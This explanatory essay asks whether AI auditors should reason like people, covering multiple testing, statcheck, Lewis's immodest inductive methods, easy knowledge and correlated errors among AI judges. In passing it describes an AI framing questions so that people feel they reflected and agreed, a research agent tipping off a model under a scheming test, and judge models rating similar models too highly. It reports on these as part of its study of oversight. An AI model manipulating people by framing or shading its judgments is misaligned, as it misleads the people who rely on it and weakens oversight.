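# Should an AI auditor reason as people do? The trade-off between verdicts people can check and criticism of human methods

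## What is the dilemma?

An auditor is a person or an AI system that examines a piece of reasoning and gives a verdict on whether its conclusion should stand. A referee who reads a manuscript for a journal is an auditor, and so is a program that recalculates the manuscript's figures. The reasoning relies on a method, which is a general way of getting from evidence or premises to conclusions, such as a statistical test, a rule of proof, or the weighing of intuitions about a moral case. Someone who carries out a sound method badly, by copying a number wrongly or skipping a step, makes an error of application. An error of method is a fault in the method itself that misleads even a person who follows it perfectly.

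Anyone who builds an AI auditor has to decide whether it should reason as people do. A shared-method auditor uses only methods that people already endorse, while a different-method auditor uses at least some that people do not use or have not endorsed. A shared-method auditor seems unable to find faults in human methods, but people have less reason to believe a different-method auditor.

The dilemma is now a practical one because AI systems already do audits. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) describes a framework for checking AI-produced research in which one AI writes both the inputs for the checking tools and the audit. In software security, *AEGIS* (2026) has one AI agent review another agent's reasoning about whether code is vulnerable to attack. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider plans to automate alignment research,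 under which AI agents would help to assess whether the next AI is safe to deploy. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) points out that the reasoning traces AI agents leave behind are usually too long for people to review, and Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) argues that deference to AIs becomes harder to avoid as they grow more capable.

### Twenty tests

Suppose a researcher measures the activity of twenty genes in a group of patients and a group of healthy people. For each gene, the researcher computes a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference between the groups at least as large as the observed one if the groups do not really differ. The researcher tests at the 5% level, meaning that a gene counts as a finding if its p-value is below 0.05. The paper reports the genes that pass.

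An auditor now recomputes all twenty tests. The arithmetic is right and every p-value is correct. The auditor finds no mistake.

But suppose that none of the twenty genes really differs. Each test then has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all twenty find nothing is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false finding is about 64%. That is nearly thirteen times the 5% that a reader might take to be the risk that the paper reports something false. *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?* notes of such a comparison that, on average, one gene in the twenty will pass by chance. With ten tests the risk is 40%, by the same formula in *Beyond the one-way ANOVA for ’omics data*. A common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the twenty genes must then meet a threshold of 0.0025,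 which lowers the risk of any false finding to just under 5%.

Something close to this auditor exists. Statcheck is a free program that scans psychology articles for statistical results, recomputes each p-value from the reported test statistic and degrees of freedom, and compares it with the printed one, allowing for rounding. It marks a gross error when the mismatch moves a result across the 0.05 significance threshold, according to *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science*. It catches many errors. *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses* cites figures showing that 49.6% of articles in prominent psychology journals from 1985 to 2013 had at least one inconsistent p-value and 12.9% had a gross error.

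Those are all errors in applying a method, whereas failing to correct for multiple testing is a flaw in the method itself. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* examined 30,717 papers and found the word "Bonferroni" in only 0.3% of them, although the median paper reported 11 tests. Eleven independent tests with no real effects behind them would have a 43% chance of producing at least one false finding. (Tests within a paper are seldom independent and some of the effects are presumably real, so this figure is only an illustration.) Recomputing the p-values does not expose this problem. The same study notes that statcheck cannot correctly evaluate p-values that have been adjusted for multiple testing, and *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* lists such adjustments among the possible causes of false alarms. The program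 therefore passes a researcher who ignores the problem and may flag one who corrects for it, treating an improvement in method as a mistake. This hardly affects its overall counts, because so few papers make the correction.

The line between the two kinds of error depends on how one states the method. If the method is "test each gene at 5% and report what passes", the researcher followed it and the fault lies in the method. If the method is "keep the paper's risk of a false finding at 5%", the researcher misapplied it. Once people understand an error in a method, they can often restate it as a failure to apply a better one.

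### The argument

Two more terms are necessary. To verify a verdict is to check it by a procedure one already trusts, without relying on the auditor's word. To endorse a verdict or a method is to accept it as right after reflecting on the reasons for it. The dilemma then runs:

1. A shared-method auditor cannot find errors of method.
2. A different-method auditor can.
3. People can verify or endorse a verdict only by methods they already hold.
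4. So an auditor is either blind to errors of method or not believable about them.

The argument does not appear to have been published in quite this form. Its parts come from epistemology and from research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend. In *Epistemic Circularity*, the philosopher William Alston (1986) asked how anyone could justify the claim that a source of belief is reliable. The obvious way to show that the senses are reliable is to collect a sample of perceptual beliefs and count how many are true, but checking them requires using the senses again. Alston held that perception, memory and reasoning all have this problem, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts. In alignment research, Bowkis and colleagues come closest to the whole dilemma. They worry that human reviewers share systematic biases, which AI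 agents then learn from human feedback, and also that AI agents will make mistakes unlike human ones and rely on arguments that people cannot follow. They list these as separate reasons why errors in AI research may go unnoticed, but do not present them as a trade-off between two designs.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove a related formal result in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim when it is free to abstain, and trusted if it is assumed to be accurate. They prove that a system that is both accurate and trusted must fail on some problems that a person can easily and provably solve. The theorem makes precise a distinction on which the dilemma depends, between a system being right and people being entitled to assume that it is, though it does not concern errors of method.

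### Which premises hold?

Premise 1 is too strong, as the twenty tests show. People found that fault with probability theory, which they already trusted. Statisticians such as John Tukey and Henry Scheffé were working on the problem in the 1950s. Anyone who doubts the algebra can run the procedure on random numbers a few thousand times and see that about 64% of the runs produce a "finding". A shared-method auditor with everything people know about probability would have caught the fault. A weaker claim is still true: an auditor cannot find a fault that none of its methods exposes. How often it misses faults for this reason depends on how narrow its range of methods is and whether it can use them to check one another. An auditor with a single method has poor prospects, and there are even proofs that certain methods always rate themselves best.

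Current AI auditors tend to be narrow. In *AEGIS*, the auditing agent may overturn a verdict only by naming a specific, material flaw from a fixed list. This sensibly guards against vague complaints, but it also excludes any fault that isn't on the list. *RAudit* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI reasoning without access to the right answers, can detect a mismatch between a derivation and its conclusion, but it cannot correct an error when the derivation is biased but internally consistent. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tried to determine which conditions in the EU's AI Act an automatic check can decide. It tested each candidate check by its agreement with a judge drawn from the same population as the original panel of models. Requiring complete agreement admitted 43 of 173 conditions, with 79.1% precision. But agreement with the judge did not measure decidability, because the judge shared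 the panel's blind spots, and no stricter threshold could fix that. A blind spot in a language model is a looser concept than an error of method, so these results don't prove the premise, but they do show that agreement among similar auditors can be weak evidence that they are right.

Premise 2 establishes less than it seems to. A different method can expose a fault that human methods miss, but it can also condemn sound methods. AI systems also may not differ from people in the way that matters. According to *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, training an AI to be aligned with people can suppress the reasoning that would lead it to question them. Where AI systems do differ, they make errors of their own. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that builds a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective) and names the file `scheming_test.py`, which alerts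 the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, and a reviewer might not think to look for it.

Most of the dispute concerns premise 3. In its favour, *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that human experts work within a shared framework that lets others reconstruct their reasons to some degree, even when the experts do not state them, while many AI systems do not. But people can sometimes check a verdict without knowing how the auditor reached it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) records a case in which a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a certain number was prime. An AI auditor accepted the claim, but a human expert did the arithmetic and found that the number is 23² × 1867. Anyone can confirm this by multiplying the factors, whether they came from trial division or from a process that nobody understands. Premise 3 is true here, but people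 can still verify the verdict by a method they already have. To reach its conclusion, the dilemma needs the further assumption that people cannot check verdicts about errors of method so easily.

However, if people can check a verdict by their own methods, a shared-method auditor with unlimited time could also have found it by working through every possible check. Without time limits, the faults that people could verify are the same ones a shared-method auditor could find, so the dilemma holds exactly as far as verification is concerned. But real auditors have limited time, and finding a fault is often much harder than checking it. A different-method auditor may be worth having for that reason alone, even if people accept only the findings they can confirm for themselves.

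Two other challenges to premise 3 concern the words "already hold". The first is that people learn new methods, and an auditor might teach them one. The second is that people accept verdicts from a source with a good record, much as they trust a thermometer without knowing how it works. Assessing a record takes only counting and induction, which people already hold, so the premise is still literally true, but it then excludes far less than it seemed to. It remains uncertain whether an auditor's success on questions people can check predicts its success on questions they can't.

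### Verifying and endorsing

Premise 3 refers to both verifying and endorsing, but a person can do either without the other. For example, a critic who thinks significance testing is misguided can still verify that a p-value is 0.03. A reader persuaded by a moral argument may endorse its conclusion even though no procedure would confirm it.

Verifying a verdict also leaves the reasoning behind it unexamined. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) studied language models that look for vulnerabilities in code and found that their reasoning was flawed as often when their verdicts were correct as when they were incorrect. Even a thoroughly reliable verdict may not give people what they wanted from the inquiry. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) accepts that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but argues that understanding is an aim of science in its own right.

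Endorsement has the opposite weakness: it depends on the audience, and an audience can accept a bad argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes showing something, which takes a good argument with justified premises, from showing it to an audience, which takes an argument the audience accepts as sound. Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* describes an AI that can predict that people will answer a question differently depending on how the AI frames it. Whichever framing the AI picks, people will feel that they have reflected and agreed. Wei Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) suggests that one remedy would be an AI able to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. That would require people to understand philosophical reasoning about as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and they currently do not.

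### Ways of differing from people

"Reasons differently" covers at least three things, and the dilemma applies to them unequally.

An auditor may differ from people only in being faster or covering more. Statcheck runs checks that a patient graduate student could do with a table of distributions, but it runs them on tens of thousands of papers. Nobody has to endorse an unfamiliar method to accept its results. Scale can still prevent people from checking a verdict in practice, because a chain of a million familiar steps is as hard to read as a chain of strange ones.

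The dilemma arises when an auditor uses different methods from people. For example, it might ignore the individual p-values and calculate how often the whole procedure of testing and reporting would mislead. Before people adopted this approach, the auditor's objection to a paper with twenty flawless tests would have sounded odd.

An auditor may also start from different assumptions and reason from them exactly as people do. Suppose each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and one gene, tested on its own, comes out significant. An auditor that began by assuming that half of such genes differ will conclude, by Bayes' rule, that there is a 94% chance this difference is real. An auditor that began by assuming that one in twenty differ will apply the same rule to the same data and arrive at 46%. Both have applied the rule correctly, so checking each other's steps will not resolve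 their disagreement. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog raises the possibility that careful reflection may make an AI system's beliefs consistent but leave them wrong, if its starting points were wrong. Carlsmith adds that when two philosophers disagree about a hard case, it is not always clear whether they began with different concepts or extended the same concept differently. So a different method can be hard to tell from a different starting point in hard cases, where the distinction would be most useful.

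### When no test settles the matter

The fault in the twenty tests was easy to see in hindsight because everyone agreed on what a false finding was and trusted the mathematics that counted them. How much weight moral intuitions deserve is harder to settle. Philosophers typically revise their intuitions about particular cases and the general principles that would explain them, each in light of the other. Carlsmith notes that intuitions usually get substantial but finite weight in this process, and that philosophers differ in how they finally reconcile the two. Someone who asks whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments could reach either answer, depending on how readily they let a principle override their intuitions about the case.

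An AI auditor might examine such a piece of reasoning and report that the author gave intuitions too much weight. Nobody can run the procedure on random numbers to see how often it goes wrong. Ethics never provides that kind of empirical feedback, as Carlsmith says, and people who come to agree may still be wrong. Wei Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) even describes philosophy as what people do with questions for which they have no other established method. One reader proposed building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and testing them against held-out examples of human reasoning. The reply was that the models might fail on entire classes of problems that nobody would have thought to test because nobody yet knew they existed.

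One way to choose between auditors is to test them on philosophical questions to which people feel sure they know the answer, and trust whichever auditor gets those right. Commenters discussed this idea under Bentham's Bulldog's essay, which the research organisation Forethought published. One of them objected that it leaves open which method should be used to decide what counts as a right answer.

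## Can a method find its own faults?

The commenter's question of which method should decide what counts as a right answer also comes up well outside philosophy. Anyone who wants to know which of several methods is the most accurate needs a method to find out, and the answer may depend on which one they use. The philosopher David Lewis's *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971) starts from this difficulty. Lewis took an inductive method to be a systematic rule for deciding, from the evidence, how strongly to believe a hypothesis. Such a rule also yields estimates of quantities, such as how fast a horse will run or how accurate a method is. A person can therefore use a method to estimate the accuracy of every available method, including itself. Lewis called a method immodest if the estimates it yields rate it at least as accurate as any rival.

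The first premise of the dilemma was that an auditor that shares people's method cannot find errors in it. The most precise reason anyone has given for something like this premise is immodesty, the property of a method that always comes out best by its own estimate. An auditor with only an immodest method will always judge that method best.

### Why trust settles on immodest methods

A method can be bad even if it comes out best by its own estimate. Lewis repeats a story about a fortune-teller who tests whether crystal-gazing is reliable by looking into her crystal ball, where she sees the answer "Yes". But a method has a serious defect if a rival comes out ahead by the method's own estimate. Someone who trusts the method and wants to be accurate should then switch to the rival. If a third method comes out ahead by the rival's estimate, they should switch again. They can stop only when they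 reach an immodest method, one that comes out best by its own estimate, so Lewis held that immodesty is necessary but not sufficient for stable trust.

He then asked how many methods in a family that Rudolf Carnap had described meet this condition. Each method estimates the chance that the next thing observed will be of a certain kind, such as the chance that the next ball drawn from an urn will be black. It adds λ imaginary observations, divided equally among the kinds, to the real ones, and its estimate is the proportion of that kind in the enlarged sample. If there are k kinds, and nᵢ of the n things observed so far are of kind i, the estimate is (nᵢ + λ/k)/(n + λ). Methods with a larger λ learn more cautiously from experience. After eight black balls and two white ones, the method with λ = 0 gives 0.80 for black, λ = 2 gives 0.75 and λ = 10 gives 0.65.

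Carnap measured accuracy by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the estimated proportions and the true ones. Lewis proved that, by this measure, exactly one λ-method is immodest on any given sample. If there are ten things in total and nobody has observed any of them, Lewis's equations imply that the method with λ = 2 recommends λ = 1.5. That method recommends a λ of about 1.17, which recommends about 0.95, and so on down towards λ = 0, the only value that recommends itself.

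When the sample is empty or contains only one kind of thing, the immodest method is λ = 0. Unfortunately, it is a terrible method in this situation, because someone who uses it becomes certain after seeing a single black ball that the next will be black too. Anyone who required a method to be both immodest and sensible would have none left. Lewis preferred to keep requiring immodesty and look for a different measure of accuracy.

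Stephen Spielman changed the requirement to disregard how accurate a method would be in circumstances that the evidence already rules out, as Lewis explained in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974). Lewis had considered a similar change in 1971 and thought that λ = 0 would still be the only immodest method before any observations. Spielman proved that with his change every λ-method is immodest on any evidence. The requirement then no longer selects an absurd method, but it doesn't help us choose a sensible one. A person who learns with λ = 2 and another who learns with λ = 10 will each find their own method best, however carefully they examine it.

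### The same result for a single forecast

The modern version of the argument needs only one forecast. Suppose a person has credence p that it will rain tomorrow, meaning that they believe it to degree p. They consider reporting some number q, which may or may not equal p. If it rains, the squared error of the report is (1 − q)², and if it stays dry the error is q². Weighting each case by the person's own credence gives the error they should expect:

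p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right is the same whatever they report. The second is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so they always expect the lowest error from reporting their own credence. At p = 0.7, they expect an error of 0.21 for their own report and 0.25 for a rival's report of 0.9.

Like Lewis's result, this depends on the measure. If we score forecasts by their distance from the outcome, without squaring it, the same person expects an error of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 and only 0.34 from reporting the rival's 0.9. They would expect the lowest error from reporting 1, although they are far from certain of rain. Statisticians call a measure strictly proper if, like squared error, it gives everyone the lowest expected error for reporting exactly what they believe. A good reason to prefer such measures is that the others reward people for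 misreporting. But choosing one guarantees that each forecaster will expect a lower error from their own credence than from any fixed alternative.

The guarantee holds even if the credence is inaccurate. Suppose it rains on 90% of the days when this person reports 0.7. Their average squared error will be 0.13 and the rival's 0.09, the reverse of the order they expected, and they could learn this only from a record of the weather.

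Immodesty is also compatible with doubt and learning. The forecaster expects an error of 0.21, so they do not consider themselves infallible. After a few hundred days of rain they may start reporting 0.9, and they will then rate 0.9 above 0.7. They can even expect a better-informed source to beat them, as long as they do not yet know its answer. But they cannot, at any given moment, look at a rival's specific number, disagree with it, and still expect it to be more accurate than their own.

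### A magazine that recommends its competitor

In a chapter of Feldman and Warfield's *Disagreement* (2010), Adam Elga argues for a similar conclusion without using a measure of accuracy. He asks readers to imagine that the magazine *Consumer Reports* reviews other consumer magazines as well as appliances. It advises people to buy only toaster X, but also to ignore *Consumer Reports* and follow *Smart Shopper*, which recommends buying only toaster Y. Nobody can follow all of this advice. Elga argues that an inductive method that recommends a competitor gives conflicting advice in the same way, because at some point the two methods will call for different responses to the same evidence.

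Elga was writing about how to respond to disagreement. On a conciliatory view, people who learn that a respected adviser disagrees with them should move at least a little towards the adviser's opinion. But advisers also disagree about conciliatory views, so someone who holds such a view will sometimes have to move away from it. Elga concluded that a coherent conciliatory view must make an exception for itself. He did not think this was arbitrary. If a reader complained that *Consumer Reports* had ranked itself first for twenty-eight years in a row, the editors could answer that they cannot present their ratings as good while telling people that contrary ratings are better.

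The editors' answer is fair, but it would be just as available to the editors of a worthless magazine.

Littlejohn (2019), in *Should we be dogmatically conciliatory?*, points out that Elga's problem differs slightly from the one that interested Lewis. A method that fails to be immodest yields a higher estimate of accuracy for a rival than for itself, while Elga's magazine contains conflicting instructions. Littlejohn also denies that conciliatory views have Elga's problem, because a person can suspend judgment about whether the conciliatory view is right and still be conciliatory. Elga answers that losing confidence in a method should change how one reasons. According to Littlejohn, that assumes a further principle connecting what people believe about methods with the methods they ought to use.

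Littlejohn's distinction matters for auditing because an auditor can cast doubt on a method without having a better one to recommend. A statistician might report that a test looks unreliable for small samples and go on using it because nothing else is available. Even if Elga is right, his argument covers only what he calls fundamental methods, which no other method governs or evaluates. Testing each of twenty genes at the 5% level isn't fundamental, because we can use probability theory to evaluate it and show that it is flawed.

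### Checking a gauge by reading the gauge

An auditor that collects a track record to avoid these abstract comparisons can still go wrong. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel gave an example in 2000. Roxanne drives a car with a reliable fuel gauge, but she has never checked it and has no evidence either way. One day the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. She also notes the reading, combines the two beliefs, and records that the gauge was right. After doing this on many days, she has a perfect record and infers that the gauge is reliable.

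Roxanne would have compiled the same perfect record with a stuck gauge. If she began by thinking the gauge was 50% likely to work, she should still think so after ten matches out of ten, because a working gauge and a broken one are equally certain to produce that result. Suppose she instead checks the gauge against a dipstick, which a working gauge matches 95% of the time and a broken one 25% of the time. One match raises the probability that the gauge works to 79%, and three independent matches raise it to 98%.

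Philosophers agree that Roxanne has gone wrong but disagree about how. Vogel blamed reliabilism, a theory of knowledge. In the simple form that Titelbaum sets out in *Tell Me You Love Me*, reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process formed it. Roxanne's eyesight, the gauge and generalising from a fair sample are all reliable, so every step is in order according to reliabilism. Vogel concluded that the theory is false. Titelbaum objects to what he calls no-lose investigations, which can support a claim but could never have counted against it.

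Stewart Cohen argued that the problem is wider, affecting any theory on which a source can give someone knowledge before they know that the source is reliable, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On such a theory, people first learn things from a source and then use that knowledge to certify the source. Cohen called this the problem of easy knowledge. In one of his examples, which McBride (2017) discusses in *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge*, Cohen's son worries that a table in a shop may be white with red lights shining on it. Without checking the lights, Cohen reasons that the table looks red, so it is red, so it is not a white table under red lights.

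The obvious remedy, requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they learn anything from it, leaves them reasoning in a circle or knowing nothing at all. They could discover its reliability only by using that source or another one, which would have to meet the same requirement, and nobody has infinitely many sources. The ancient sceptics raised this difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of the criterion. Cohen wanted to allow that people can know some things before they check the source. According to a reply to him, *Easy knowledge* (2005), his solutions relied on separating such knowledge from a more reflective kind and on limiting what people may infer from it.

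William Alston, whose argument about the senses came up earlier, was more tolerant of circularity. He held that if perception is in fact reliable, and people don't have to establish this before trusting it, then a record of true perceptions can justify believing that perception is reliable. The record can't persuade someone who doubts perception, because they will doubt every item in it. In later work, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he conceded that this gives little help to anyone trying to tell good sources from bad. A crystal-gazer could also say that if crystal-gazing is reliable, its record shows that it is.

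For an auditor, Alston's concession matters more than the dispute about knowledge, because an audit is meant to separate sound methods from unsound ones. A check that both would pass cannot do that, even if it gives someone with a sound method a justified belief.

### Using one method to check another

Roxanne's mistake was to rely on the gauge alone when she could have used a dipstick. People can often check one method with another in the same way. A stick half under water looks bent, but someone who runs a hand along it can feel that it is straight. Psychologists discovered faults in eyewitness memory by comparing what witnesses recalled with film of the event. The simulation that shows the problem with twenty uncorrected tests requires only counting, and doesn't assume that the tests were a good idea. In each case people already trusted the second method, so a shared-method auditor could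 have used it.

Alston argued that nobody can justify every belief along with every principle used to justify it, because anyone who tries soon has to assume what they set out to show. But he allowed that people may be able to isolate and argue for any particular assumption, though not for all of them at once.

Otto Neurath, a philosopher in the Vienna Circle, illustrated this predicament by comparing people who revise their knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never put it into dry dock. They can replace any plank as long as they stand on others.

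The rebuilding might proceed by the back-and-forth revision of principles and intuitions that Carlsmith describes. Nelson Goodman set out this procedure for rules of inference in the 1950s, and John Rawls later named it reflective equilibrium and applied it to justice. When a rule conflicts with a judgment about a particular case, people give up whichever they are less willing to keep, and they continue until their rules and judgments fit together. For example, a researcher might accept the rule "report every result with a p-value below 0.05" and also judge that a study of pure noise should seldom produce a discovery. The simulation shows that the researcher can't keep both, and most people who see it give up the rule.

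However, the procedure can expose an error only when something conflicts with it. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett objected in 1980 that some people accept the gambler's fallacy both as a rule and in particular cases. These people believe that a run of reds at roulette makes black more likely, and when they see such a run, they feel that black is due. Their rule and their judgments agree, but both are wrong. They might change their minds if they also studied probability or kept a tally of spins, and defenders of reflective equilibrium usually do ask people to consider a wider range of theories and evidence. But this answer relies on another method that conflicts with the fallacy, and such a method may not always be available.

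When methods conflict, people also need a way to decide between them. If they trust touch over sight when judging a stick in water, they have some policy for weighing the two. They can examine that policy too, but whatever they ultimately use to settle such conflicts is fundamental in Elga's sense, and his argument applies to it. So having many methods lets people find fault with any one of them, but their overall way of weighing methods still cannot coherently recommend a competitor.

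### Methods that refute themselves

A method can sometimes expose its own faults. Early set theory relied on the principle that, for any condition, there is a set of all the things that meet it. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the condition of not being a member of oneself. Most sets meet this condition. The set of all cats, for example, is not a cat, so it is not a member of itself. Let R be the set of all sets that meet the condition. If R is a member of itself, it fails the condition, so it is not a member of R. If R is not a member of itself, it meets the condition, so it is a member of R. Either way there is a contradiction.

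Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege about this in 1902, when the second volume of Frege's work on the foundations of arithmetic was in press. The contradiction followed from Frege's own principles by his own rules, so the error was clearly in his method, not in how he applied it. An auditor using only those principles and rules could have derived the contradiction.

This is consistent with the results about immodesty, which apply only to coherent methods, because naive set theory is incoherent. In standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, including the statement that naive set theory is sound. Mathematicians rejected the theory because they also held that contradictions cannot be true. Nearly everyone agrees, but a few philosophers don't, and some of them keep the principle about sets and accept the contradiction.

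Nor did the paradox show which part of the theory to change. Russell's solution was to sort sets into levels and forbid any set from containing members of its own level or a higher one. Ernst Zermelo instead allowed a condition to pick out members only from a set that already exists. Both remove the contradiction, and the paradox by itself does not favour either. And the absence of a contradiction proves much less than its presence. A stuck gauge is consistent, as is the belief that black is due. (By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot even prove that it is consistent.)

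### Feyerabend's case for an outside standard

Paul Feyerabend thought there was a more basic limit on a method's ability to repair itself. In *Against Method* he argued that people cannot examine the assumptions they always use by relying on those same assumptions. They need a contrasting set from outside, and have to invent one if none exists.

His case rests on episodes from the history of science. One is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid, which Robert Brown studied in 1827. Nineteenth-century thermodynamics implied that a fluid at a uniform temperature cannot keep doing work indefinitely, yet the particles never stop moving. In retrospect, the motion refutes that version of the theory. But physicists could not have shown this by tracking the heat and work exchanged by one particle, because the random fluctuations they needed to detect would also have disturbed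 their instruments. In 1905 Einstein used the rival theory that heat is the motion of molecules to predict how far the particles would drift on average in a given time, and Jean Perrin's measurements soon confirmed the prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend* reports his conclusion that an anomaly can sometimes refute an established theory only after someone has invented an alternative.

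Feyerabend made a stronger claim about Galileo. Opponents of a moving earth pointed out that a stone dropped from a tower lands at its foot. If the earth were turning, they argued, the tower would move a long way during the fall (about a kilometre in three seconds at Italy's latitude), and the stone would land far behind it. The argument assumes that a stone which appears to fall straight down really is moving straight down, an assumption so familiar that hardly anyone had noticed it. Experimental History's *The Anarchist and the Hockey Stick* quotes a passage in which Feyerabend recommends asserting that the earth moves and then asking which changes would remove the contradiction. He adds that the contradiction may last for decades or even centuries, and that the examination cannot begin unless people tolerate it.

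If Feyerabend is right about these cases, people sometimes need to imagine an alternative theory before they can find the faults in the one they hold. That doesn't mean the critic has to reason differently from people. Copernicus and Einstein constructed their alternatives with mathematics that their colleagues understood, and Perrin tested Einstein's theory by measuring displacements under a microscope. The standard came from outside the theory under examination but still from human reasoning, so a shared-method auditor could have proposed it too, provided that its designers let it explore hypotheses that conflict with accepted facts. An auditor that can only raise objections from an approved list, like the one in *AEGIS*, could not have.

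The better argument for an auditor that reasons differently from people is again that it might save time. Nearly eighty years passed between Brown's observations and Einstein's prediction, and an auditor with unfamiliar ways of generating hypotheses might have thought of the alternative much sooner.

### How far the premise reaches

The first premise is true of an auditor that always uses the same coherent method, if we measure accuracy in one of the ways that make such methods immodest. The auditor can discover that its past answers were wrong and can sensibly estimate how often its future answers will be wrong. But it will never conclude that a specific rival way of handling the same evidence would be more accurate than its own.

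People, by contrast, have accumulated many methods that fit together badly, and most of the discoveries described above began with a misfit. This suggests a risk in building AI auditors. A developer who notices that an auditor gives different answers when it uses different methods may train it until the answers agree. This improves the auditor if the training corrects whichever method was wrong, but training that only makes the methods agree removes the evidence of the fault without fixing it.

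The premise is also true of any fault that all human methods share, including the methods people use to invent alternatives. Nobody can give an example of such a fault, because if people can describe and establish a fault, some human method has exposed it. For the same reason, the long history of people correcting their own methods shows that they can find faults but is little help in estimating how many they miss.

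A standard technique for estimating how many errors remain in a document has the same limitation. Suppose one reviewer finds twenty errors, another finds fifteen, and twelve of these are the same. The second reviewer found twelve of the first one's twenty, or 60%. If the second reviewer finds 60% of all errors, then their fifteen imply a total of about twenty-five. Together the reviewers have found twenty-three, so about two are left. But this assumes that the second reviewer is as likely to catch an error the first one missed as one the first one found. If the document also contains thirty errors of a kind that neither reviewer can detect, the counts will be the same, and the estimate will still be that two are left.

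## Do AI auditors make different mistakes from people and from each other?

The estimate of two remaining errors failed because there were thirty errors that neither reviewer could detect. Using an AI auditor as the second reviewer carries the same risk if it misses what people miss, and adding more AI auditors will not help much if they all miss the same things. Researchers can partly test for shared mistakes by giving people and AI systems questions with known answers and recording who gets which ones wrong.

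### Measuring shared mistakes

Two accurate auditors will agree most of the time simply because both are usually right, so a high rate of agreement reveals little about their mistakes. In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues corrected for this with a measure they named error consistency, which they used to compare image classifiers with people. Let c be the share of questions on which two auditors are both right or both wrong, and let e be the share we would expect if their errors were independent. If their accuracies are a and b, then e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), and

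error consistency = (c − e)/(1 − e)

The result is 0 if their errors coincide only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they always coincide.

Suppose two auditors each answer 80 out of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on about 64 questions and both wrong on about four, so their expected agreement, e, would be 0.68. If they are instead both wrong on ten, they are both right on 70, and their observed agreement, c, is 0.80. Their error consistency is then (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.375.

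Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, object that this measure treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Their alternative, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement or CAPA, has the same form but counts agreement only when two models give the same answer. It also takes account of how confident they are. Here c is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities, averaged over all the questions. If p and q are the average probabilities that they assign to the correct option, the agreement expected by chance is

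e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)m

where m is the average of 1/(number of options − 1). With four options, m is 1/3.

If the two auditors above are certain of every answer, e is 0.653. If they also chose the same wrong option on six of the ten questions that both got wrong, c is 0.76 and CAPA is 0.31. CAPA would be 0.13 if they had never chosen the same wrong option, but error consistency would be 0.375 in both cases.

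### How alike AI systems err

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether AI judges favour models that make similar errors to their own. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions in both multiple-choice and free-form versions. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and how similar its errors were to each judge's. Nine judge models then marked the free-form answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is legitimate, since accurate models resemble accurate judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although they scored 41% and 51% respectively on the multiple-choice version.

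The likely reason is that a judge that makes the same mistake as a model will mark the mistake as correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models share mistakes by comparing 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against one third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. The paper also found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones, because a judge cannot give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong. An auditor can therefore mistake an improvement for an error, as statcheck does when a researcher corrects for multiple testing.

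The one-third baseline assumes that the wrong options are equally tempting, which they rarely are. If 70% of those who answer wrongly choose one option, 20% another and 10% the last, two independent reasoners will choose the same option on 54% of the questions they both get wrong. The questions may therefore account for much of the agreement. Shared errors still make a second model less useful for catching the first one's mistakes, but this explanation suggests that people might choose the same wrong options too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on a test of Colombian law.

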